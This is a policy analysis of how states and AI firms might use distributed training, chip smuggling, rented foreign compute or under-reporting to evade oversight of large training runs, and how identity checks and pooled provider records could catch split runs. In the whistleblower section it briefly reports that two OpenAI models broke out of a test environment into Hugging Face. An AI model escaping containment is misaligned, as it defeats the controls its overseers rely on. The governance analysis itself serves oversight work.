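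Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In written testimony, he denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and said that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). These statements confirm that smuggling happens but do not establish its scale.

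### Where the smuggled chips end up

Distributed training would help China use smuggled chips only if they were scattered across many sites. Much of the evidence suggests that buyers gather them in ordinary data centres. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes a $120 million order of servers containing 2,400 H100s for one Chinese customer. Epoch AI identifies the buyer as an electrical appliance company and notes that the order was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff. Those chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in four months at a single site.

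Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that a senior US official said DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The official did not publish evidence. If the claim is true, a leading developer has already obtained enough smuggled chips to train a model.

Other chips probably end up scattered. Journalists in 2024 found between 70 and 100 sellers, many of whom handled only dozens of chips a month. One seller said companies usually ordered 200 or 300 at a time. These reports describe the sellers better than the buildings where buyers installed the chips, so the share in small clusters is unknown.

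China could gather smuggled chips in one place even if they were scattered among many owners. Selling them is legal inside China, so owners there have little reason to hide them from local authorities. The government could buy the chips, requisition them or order their owners to cooperate, and then move them into one data center. This would take time, require a large power supply at the site and interrupt the owners' use of the chips. Distributed training could help China avoid some of these problems.

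Distributed training would not help China evade the export controls, however, because they work by stopping chips on their way to China. Once chips arrive, American inspectors cannot enter the building that holds them, whether it has 200 chips or 20,000. Only a treaty with inspections would give China a reason to spread smuggled chips across sites to hide them.

Pooling the whole stock would also be technically difficult. Nvidia's B200 is more than three times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, whereas Google's mixed-hardware test of Decoupled DiLoCo covered a speed difference of only 18 percent. Huawei's chips need different software from Nvidia's. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not repair a smuggled cluster that broke down.

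China is nevertheless openly pursuing this kind of pooling. In December 2025 it announced a network that joins data centres across 40 cities over fast optical links. The network lets developers use computing power that China has already built in different regions, but it offers almost no concealment because its operators know where every site is.

### Why rented chips are different

A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia or Japan can use them without bringing them into China. This was usually legal until November 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent had made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200s. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted US technology through clouds in other countries.

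Estimates of total rented compute are even less certain than estimates of smuggling. ChinaTalk's figure of about a million H100-equivalents relies on known projects, tender documents and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could increase China's computing power by more than 60 percent.

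ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use all this capacity for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel between the sites. Low-communication training largely answers that objection, and a developer can also avoid the delay by completing a run inside one large rented cluster. Just Security describes Chinese laboratories carrying training data to Southeast Asia in person, so the cluster there doesn't need a fast link to China.

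A renter has less control than the owner of a smuggled server. The cloud provider keeps records of its customers and can end the service at any time, whereas nobody abroad can switch off a server that has already reached China. But cutting off a renter does not recover a model that the renter has finished training and downloaded, so the provider has to notice the misuse during the run.

Providers' records are useful only if somebody checks them. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. In an article quoted by Chip Briefing, Michelle Nie of CNAS writes that the case came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

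### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced new restrictions on remote access in mid-November, which took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based, or with an ultimate parent based, in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

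The new threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in US export rules. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Tencent's deal in Japan was more than 40 times that size.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Those that continue without one may lose access to future chips. Carnegie found that many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia had five- to seven-year contracts, so the rule could end some contracts early. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described Chinese developers as under pressure from both the US government and American AI companies.

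BIS applies the threshold to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which share resources, balance work and copy data between them "as a unified whole". A provider therefore cannot avoid the rule by splitting one customer's chips among its own linked data centres.

The rule is less clear about compute structuring across several unrelated companies, which might never have agreed to link their facilities. A cluster of 760 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about five and a half weeks, but a 10^25 FLOP run would take just over a year. Low-communication training across several clusters could shorten the larger run considerably, though it would be less efficient.

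Distributed training could most help a state under export controls evade oversight here. BIS could reduce the problem by counting all the computing power that one customer and its affiliates rent, whoever owns the data centers. It is accepting public comments on the rule until January 2027.

Such a count would require cloud companies to know who their customers are. The Biden administration proposed identity checks for cloud customers in January 2024, and Nie notes that the Trump administration has proposed them too, but in 2026 ChinaTalk was still calling for the government to implement them. The Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud access, has passed the House. Nie argues that it would work only with effective identity checks, because providers cannot refuse prohibited customers they do not recognise.

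The customer on the contract may also be an intermediary. Foreign organisations on the US Entity List need a licence to receive American technology, and Just Security reports that Chinese technology companies set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. Identity checks would therefore have to establish who owns the customer and who uses the model, which takes more work than checking a company's registration.

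### Catching diverted chips

The United States has mostly relied on prosecutions and the Entity List to deter smugglers. It added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the list on 23 November 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). Rhodium also cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation of Megaspeed and delayed the listing for months. Any missing chips could have been in use long before the listing.

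The Chip Security Act is intended to find diverted chips sooner. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can show whether somebody has diverted them. This could be a location signal from the chip, a statement by the company or a periodic inspection. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner could move chips before a periodic inspection and that the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

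The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account.

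The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but senators were considering it and two other chip bills for the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, backed a set of chip restrictions for the defence bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Location tracking works on each chip separately, so spreading chips across many sites would not defeat it. But the tracking requirement would apply to chips exported or transferred after it took effect, so it would do little about the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have probably already moved.

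Informers could help with the older chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would give people who report export violations a share of the resulting fines. A diversion scheme needs sellers and shippers, any of whom might report it for the reward, though staff at a guarded site in China would be harder to persuade.

Enforcement could greatly widen the US lead over China in computing power. Rhodium models a scenario in which Washington stops smuggling and unlicensed remote access and also withdraws the H200 licences. In 2027, the US would then have 12 times the computing power that Chinese firms could use, compared with 6 times otherwise. The scenario combines the three measures, so it does not show how much each would contribute.

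### Russia

Russia has no factory that can make advanced AI chips, and its chip designers lost access to Taiwan's TSMC after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Huawei is not a dependable substitute. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that the company had put off plans to sell AI chips abroad.

No public estimate of smuggled AI chips in Russia is as detailed as those for China. Most US prosecutions over exports to Russia have involved parts for weapons and aircraft, but larger shipments of AI hardware have also occurred. According to trade records, an Indian pharmaceutical company exported about 1,100 advanced Dell servers to Russia in 2024, for around $300 million. Servers of that type usually hold eight AI chips each, so the shipments may have contained several thousand chips.

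Russia could therefore probably gather enough chips in one place for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP. For a much larger run, it would have to combine the computing power of its banks, technology companies and state laboratories. Distributed training might make that easier, but Russia would use it to overcome a shortage, not to hide the run.

### Iran

Iran has neither an advanced chip industry nor legal access to American AI chips, and US sanctions bar American cloud companies from most business with it. As with Russia, the known smuggling cases mainly concern electronics for drones, missiles and other weapons. They show that Iran has working supply networks, but small components are much easier to smuggle than racks of servers.

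The order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million gives a rough grey-market price of $50,000 per chip, including the server. At that price, the 320 chips needed for a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP would cost $16 million, and the 3,200 needed for 10^25 FLOP would cost $160 million. A state that has earned tens of billions of dollars a year from oil under sanctions could afford either, though it might have to pay more than a Chinese buyer.

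The smaller of these runs would fit in one modest building, so Iran would not need to distribute it. Distribution would help if Iran could get only a few dozen chips at a time and had to leave some with partners abroad. Iran would then depend on foreign hosts and internet links that another government could cut.

### North Korea

North Korea is the poorest of the four states and has no advanced chip production, but the FBI held it responsible for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. At $50,000 a chip, that sum would buy 30,000 H100s, nearly enough for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP.

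The real number would be much lower. North Korea loses part of what it steals when it converts the money, and it has other uses for the rest, including its nuclear and missile programmes. A purchase of 30,000 chips would also be larger than almost any case on Epoch AI's list. A cluster of a few hundred chips is more realistic, and would cost about 1 percent of what North Korea stole from Bybit.

Such a cluster would be enough for a 10^24 FLOP training run at one guarded site. Spreading the chips across the country would add technical work for a state with few experienced AI engineers and an unreliable electricity supply.

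North Korea could more plausibly gain from distributed training by renting chips abroad. American prosecutors have repeatedly charged people with helping North Korean computer workers get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The same deception might get past a cloud provider's customer checks, and splitting the run across several small accounts would attract less attention than using one large one. The run could still end if investigators linked a payment or identity to North Korea.

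## Large AI firms: what they could gain and lose by evading reporting

Unlike North Korea, the largest AI firms buy chips openly and in huge numbers, and several already train models across distant sites. They therefore have the hardware and the engineers to split up a training run and hide it. Whether a firm would want to do so depends on how much the rules burden it and what it would lose if someone exposed it.

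### Why firms train across several sites

Google was an early user of multi-cluster training. *Multicluster training*, a set of notes on the technique, quotes the head of Google Cloud describing the first Gemini as "trained across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". Each group of 4,096 chips held a copy of the model, and the groups synchronised over fast links. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said in remarks quoted in *GPT-4.5* that the company needed several clusters for that model because no single one had enough computing power.

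Such sites may be close together. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four neighbouring buildings. But the distances have grown. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. That October, Microsoft opened a data centre in Atlanta that works on the same training jobs as its site in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* reports that the company has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre for the network, some of it new and some bought years earlier.

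Google has since shown that a firm can manage with much slower links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, a speed that existing links between data centres can often provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation. The connections were also well below the treaty draft's 25 Gbit/s limit, but the draft would still count the sites as one cluster because they were working on the same job.

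None of these firms appears to have spread its training to avoid oversight. Microsoft says it is building a second site so far from the first because of the availability of land and power, and it announced the network with photographs. Firms also still favour single sites. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive said the company was training what he expected to be the world's best model at its first site in Abilene, Texas, according to *GPT-6*. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

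### A design for 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (Sevilla and Troynikov, 2025) shows how far a firm could take this approach. It describes a 10 GW training run that would use spare capacity at 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. A data centre beside each plant would draw between 300 and 800 MW, and 4,800 km of fibre would connect the sites in a ring. They could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, using a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4.

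All the sites in this design exchange updates after every step instead of using low-communication training, so the model should learn as much from each operation as it would at a single site. Each step takes about 4.8 seconds of computing, and the exchange has to finish within a quarter of a second to keep the delay under 5 percent. Light travels the length of the fibre in only 24 milliseconds, so capacity is the harder requirement. Each link has to carry 6 million Gbit/s, 30 times as much as a large transatlantic cable.

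Even so, the network would cost only about $410 million, of which $290 million is for laying fibre and the rest for switches. That is less than 1 percent of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and the chips would cost another $150 billion. The extra engineering and the permits for digging across state lines may deter firms more than the price.

Large AI firms would turn to distributed training mainly to get enough power. American grid operators take more than 55 months to process connection requests above 200 MW, and utilities hesitate to invest in a huge supply for one customer that might go bankrupt. Sevilla and Troynikov nevertheless expect firms to build the largest single sites they can and to spread out only when they can't get the electricity any other way. They expect training runs above 10 GW to be split across sites of hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts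 each.

Sites of that size would not help a firm hide its training. Satellites can usually recognise an undisguised data centre of 10 MW or more, and the smallest site in the design is 30 times that size. Sevilla and Troynikov see little benefit in using a thousand or more very small sites, except perhaps to conceal them. A regulator who found a large firm training across that many small sites would therefore have good reason to ask why.

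### What a firm could gain by evading

Today's rules rarely delay training. The EU requires a notification, but the developer can continue training without waiting for approval. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report by the time a firm releases a model. The European Commission's new powers to evaluate and restrict models could delay sales, which gives a firm some reason to keep a model out of the systemic-risk class. However, the Commission can place a model in that class based on its capabilities alone.

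A firm gains more from keeping its runs secret from rivals, since a competitor could learn a lot from a run's size and timing. But it can do most of what the law requires and still keep that secrecy. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer may black out trade secrets in its published documents, and its incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from the state's public records law.

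Hiding one run would also leave most of a large firm's duties in place. Once a large developer has trained one model above California's threshold, it must publish and follow a safety framework. Hiding a second model would let it avoid little more than the transparency report for that model.

A binding limit on training, such as a cap or a pause, would change this. A firm that obeyed would have to stop training or shrink its next model, so it could gain a lead over every competitor that complied by cheating. It might also cheat because it suspected others already were. A firm could try to move the training run to a country with weaker rules, but if the limit applied everywhere, it would have to hide the run or give it up.

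### Fines beside the price of a run

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's attorney general can seek and only from large developers. An earlier version allowed $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York also cut the fines in its RAISE Act, which the governor signed in its final form in March 2026. The new maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Enforcement of the act starts in January 2027. The amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, so spreading out its chips would not help a firm avoid the definition.

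The EU's fines are much larger. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for intentional or negligent offences, including giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a firm with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue.

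The table compares these fines with the $190 million that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost at October's rental prices. It includes California's vetoed SB 1047 because, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes, that bill's fines depended on the cost of the computation.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Fine for a firm with $50 billion turnover | Share of the run's price |
|---|---|---|---|
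| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.5% |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | 0.5% |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $3 million | 1.6% |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), first violation | 10% of compute cost | $19 million | 10% |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), later violations | 30% of compute cost | $57 million | 30% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1.5 billion | 790% |

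An EU fine could be far below the maximum, because the Commission must consider how serious the offence was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel the fine. The chance of being caught may also be low. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff.

Other losses are harder to estimate. Banks, hospitals and government departments tend to require their suppliers to obey the law, and some would probably stop buying from a firm that had deceived a regulator. Investors could sue if the firm had told them it was complying. The European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, which could cost a large firm more than any fine.

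### When evasion would pay

Evading a rule makes financial sense only if

gain > cost of hiding the run + (chance of exposure × losses if exposed)

Suppose a firm with $50 billion in turnover could save $10 million by escaping today's disclosure duties for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Splitting the run over eight sites with low-communication training would add about $95 million to its cost, given the 1.5-fold penalty Sevilla derived. The firm would lose money even if nobody found out. It could avoid most of that penalty by using its own dedicated fibre, but the fibre would help investigators work out that the sites were connected.

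A firm could simply give the regulator a false total, at almost no cost. If this saved the firm $10 million, a $1 million fine would not deter it even if discovery were certain, but the EU's maximum fine would deter it once the chance of discovery passed 0.7 percent. The EU's fine therefore gives a firm that sells in Europe a much stronger reason to report honestly than either state's fine does.

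Now suppose that a cap would cost the same firm $5 billion by keeping its next model off the market. Even if it were certain to be caught, the firm would be $3.4 billion better off evading the cap, after paying for the split run and the EU's maximum fine. If it also lost access to the EU for a year, and made a fifth of its sales there, the fine and lost sales would total $11.5 billion. Evasion would then lose money on average if the chance of being caught exceeded about 43 percent.

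The $10 million and $5 billion figures are assumptions, and executives don't decide whether to break the law on financial grounds alone. But the gap between the two cases is so large that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact amounts. Penalties large enough to enforce a duty to disclose would be far too small to enforce a cap. A cap would need penalties closer to losing the model or prosecuting those responsible.

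### What staff could reveal

A firm that hides a run from regulators must also hide it from its employees or rely on their silence. SB 53 gives some employees strong protection if they speak up. A firm may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the firm about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the firm must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who has made a report through it.

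However, the definition of a covered employee includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who schedule work on the chips and the technicians who install them are the most likely to notice an undeclared run, but few of them have those responsibilities. The rest would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections before it passed, even though outside companies may build and maintain some of the sites.

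*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the EU has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. The AI Act also extends the EU's whistleblower directive, which protects contractors as well as employees, to reports of infringements. European regulators need such sources. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post.

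A dispute at OpenAI that began with the Hugging Face incident shows what staff may risk by talking to outsiders. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said they had violated policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The three accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the incident. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing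 them.

OpenAI has not publicly explained what the researchers did, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The dispute did not involve an undeclared training run or a report to a regulator, but it exposes a gap in SB 53, whose list of protected recipients omits outside evaluators, even those the firm has invited. The researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged others from speaking openly. If they are right, the firm's remaining staff are a weaker deterrent than before. But the dismissals did not silence the researchers, and a firm hiding an illegal run would take a large risk each time it fired someone who knew about it.

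### What chip ownership can show

Heim and Pilz argued in Transformer that regulators could easily watch the dozen or so firms able to train a frontier model, largely by tracking their chip purchases. Newer data support the claim that there are few such firms. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

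Purchase records leave out some of the computing power that large AI firms hold. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that consists of chips it designed itself. Nvidia's sales records would therefore miss nearly a fifth of the world total at Google alone. A government could get the missing figures only by asking Google or the factories that make its chips.

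The public estimates are also partly guesswork. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. Epoch also assigns a significant minority of the world's computing power to an "Other" category. Regulators with the power to demand invoices could make much better estimates, so the weakness is more in the public data than in the method.

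A more basic problem is that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. SpaceXAI, for example, owns the Colossus 1 data centre, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of the computing power that five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

Renting makes a developer easier to monitor in one respect, because the cloud provider keeps its own records and has less reason to lie about them. If OpenAI gave a false total for a run in a Microsoft data centre, a regulator could detect it from Microsoft's logs. Google trains its models largely on its own chips in its own buildings, so a regulator examining Google would have only Google's records to check.

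Even perfect ownership data would reveal little about a particular training run. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete 23 such runs a month. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, the site could pass the EU's threshold in around 16 hours and California's in less than a week. Nobody outside the site could distinguish such a run from its ordinary work.

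### Under-reporting without distribution

A large firm could thus conceal a training run more easily in a declared data centre than by distributing it across sites. The run would be among thousands of legitimate jobs, and the firm could leave it out of its reports or understate its size. Distribution would add sites, staff and network traffic without making the run much harder to spot. It would become useful mainly if inspectors started measuring what the firm's declared chips were doing, because a prohibited run would then have to use chips elsewhere.

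A firm can understate a run without lying, since developers can disagree in good faith about what to count. SB 53's definition covers later rounds of training but doesn't mention computation used to generate training data with another model. Suppose a firm uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and 4 × 10^25 to produce synthetic text for it. The model exceeds California's threshold of 10^26 only if the computation for the synthetic text counts. Similar disputes could arise over abandoned runs, or over a small model trained on the outputs of a much larger one.

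These questions are becoming more important as developers spend more of their computation outside the original training run. Sevilla and Troynikov expect much of the work in a very large cluster to go to synthetic data and to the attempts that models make during reinforcement learning. A regulator cannot settle these questions from a model's capabilities. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. A low declared total for a strong new model may well be accurate.

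By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions and consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. Verification would probably require access to a firm's records of which jobs ran on which chips. SB 1047 would have required annual audits by independent assessors, who could have examined such records, but SB 53 dropped the requirement.

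## Countries with weak AI oversight as hosts

Regulators usually have no power to enter data centres abroad, even if they can demand records from firms at home. A developer might therefore train in a compute haven, a jurisdiction with substantial AI computing capacity and weak oversight of its use. The developer could also split a training run among several havens so that no single government sees all of it.

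Splitting a training run across countries wastes some computation, so a developer that finds one large country whose government does not check training runs has little reason to use a second. Splitting helps when each host country is too small for the whole run, checks only what happens within its borders, or might give in to foreign pressure.

### Which countries qualify

Many countries could house the 3,200 H100s needed for a 90-day training run of 10^25 FLOP, but a 10^27 FLOP run of the same length would need a hundred times as many.

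The Gulf states are planning data centres on the larger scale. According to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), the agreement that the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced in May 2025 includes a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, one year's imports could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about a month. Saudi Arabia's deals include over $80 billion in cross-border AI investment. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) attributes the region's appeal to cheap energy, permissive rules on where to build, and sovereign wealth. Distance from users matters little for training, though data centres that answer queries work better nearby.

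Malaysia's data center capacity has also grown quickly. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, on the US export rule of January 2025, one speaker said the country was adding about 3 GW, though not all of that would necessarily hold AI chips. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending billions of dollars on new facilities across Southeast Asia, where American firms are competing for the same space.

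Weak oversight is harder to measure. As of 2025, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had AI strategies and ethical principles but no general AI statute, and Malaysia had voluntary guidelines. A developer in such a country has no general duty to report a training run, so it doesn't need to hide the run from the host government. South Korea already has a law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026 with duties for models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. South Korea is still a riskier place to evade oversight, because officials can start enforcing an existing law much sooner than a legislature can pass a new one.

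The United States nearly meets both tests. It has more AI computing power than any other country, and its federal framework for frontier developers is voluntary. Shah and Feldman describe the 2024 federal proposal to make cloud providers verify their customers as "effectively dead".

A country without an AI law may still have some oversight, because the United States attaches conditions to the chips it exports. An older Transformer article describes a programme that gives approved foreign data centres easier access to American chips if they meet security standards. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. But these controls are meant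 to keep chips from China, not to measure training runs. A Malaysian data centre could comply with them while an Australian customer trained a very large model there without telling anyone.

Over time, more countries will have enough computing capacity to host training. Egan writes that the computation needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a country with an eighth of the capacity could train an equally capable model two years later.

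### Who operates the foreign sites

Foreign companies often run data centres, and their home governments may then have legal power over the sites. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total investment value. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the American share of the value was 56 percent.

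International law allows a state to regulate its own companies abroad. The US government could therefore order an American operator in Malaysia to keep records, report on customers or cut off service.

To find the projects, the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries, and searched by hand where it returned nothing clear. They manually reviewed the data, which came from news articles, government announcements and industry reports. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Chip counts were public for few projects, so the researchers used investment as a proxy for computing capacity. The 48 percent is the American operators' share of $360 billion in existing and planned projects.

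The team could not identify an operator for 36 percent of that value. The American share is therefore between 48 percent, if American companies ran none of the unidentified part, and 84 percent, if they ran all of it. The team attributed only 5 percent of the value to Chinese companies, but thinks this figure is probably too low because China publishes little about its projects. Investment is also a rough guide to computing power, because construction costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts.

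The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements. At Sevilla's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, the Abu Dhabi campus alone would cost about $150 billion, more than 40 percent of the value of all 775 projects. The result could change considerably depending on who operates it.

Richardson and colleagues combine their figure with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48 percent of the remainder brings the share over which the US government might have legal power to about 76 percent. However, the 54 percent comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of the biggest cloud companies, so it is a weaker guide to the smaller sites an evader might prefer.

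An evader would also avoid American operators if it could. The dataset includes more than $10 billion of projects in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Less than 2 percent of that sum would pay for enough H100s to complete a 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days. The H100s for a 10^27 FLOP run would cost more than the whole sum, so American operators would be much harder to avoid.

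Even with a legal claim, control depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements with the host country, as Richardson and colleagues point out. The United States also has no federal requirement to report training runs, so it has no such rule to extend to its operators abroad.

### Why separate checks miss a split run

Suppose several countries require cloud providers to report any customer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer divides a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP equally among five providers in five countries. Each provider sees only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, so it correctly reports nothing. More careful checks by each provider would not help, because none of them knows how much compute the developer used at the other four. The five governments would have the same problem if each collected records only from providers in its own country.

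To find the total, somebody has to receive all five figures and know they belong to the same customer. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require providers to identify their customers, as banks already must. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that providers could act as intermediaries between regulators and AI firms by keeping records, verifying developers' claims and sometimes enforcing rules.

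*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes combining identity checks with pooled records. Providers would report large jobs to a central body, which could use customer identifiers instead of names to protect privacy. The body would add up the compute used by a customer's successive jobs and by simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data. Providers would have to report jobs well below the legal threshold, since the parts of a split run are smaller than the whole. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs from about 10^24 FLOP.

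Their conclusion that detection is probably feasible is more convincing for frontier runs than for small ones. They assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training, but many more could host part of a 10^25 FLOP run. Their evidence on distributed training also comes from models of up to a billion parameters, far smaller than Covenant-72B. They acknowledge that their method would fail if the parts of a run barely needed to communicate.

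The method also depends on good identity checks. If a developer used a different front company in each of five countries, the central body would see five unrelated customers unless the providers found out who owned the companies. Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that work on customer identification and workload monitoring was too slow to keep up with the risk.

Seferis and Fist consider politics the main obstacle, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure. A compute haven could undermine the system by refusing to share its records, even if every other country took part.

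Recent American measures cover only part of the problem. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). But a provider hosting a modest part of a split training run may see nothing suspicious.

A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) makes "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" at the receiving company a condition of the export licence, to prevent unauthorised remote access. The United States could put the same condition on chip exports to the Gulf and Southeast Asia, which would introduce identity checks in countries whose own laws don't require them.

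### How far the comparison with tax havens goes

Countries with weak AI oversight are usually compared to offshore financial centres. In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) expected AI companies to exploit differences between national laws much as wealthy people and criminals do with money. In one of his examples, a Bermudan holding company runs an Irish firm's algorithm in a Brazilian data centre and sends the profits to Guernsey. He also compared AI with shipping, where many owners register their vessels in Panama or Liberia under "flags of convenience" to avoid stricter rules elsewhere, and the registering countries profit.

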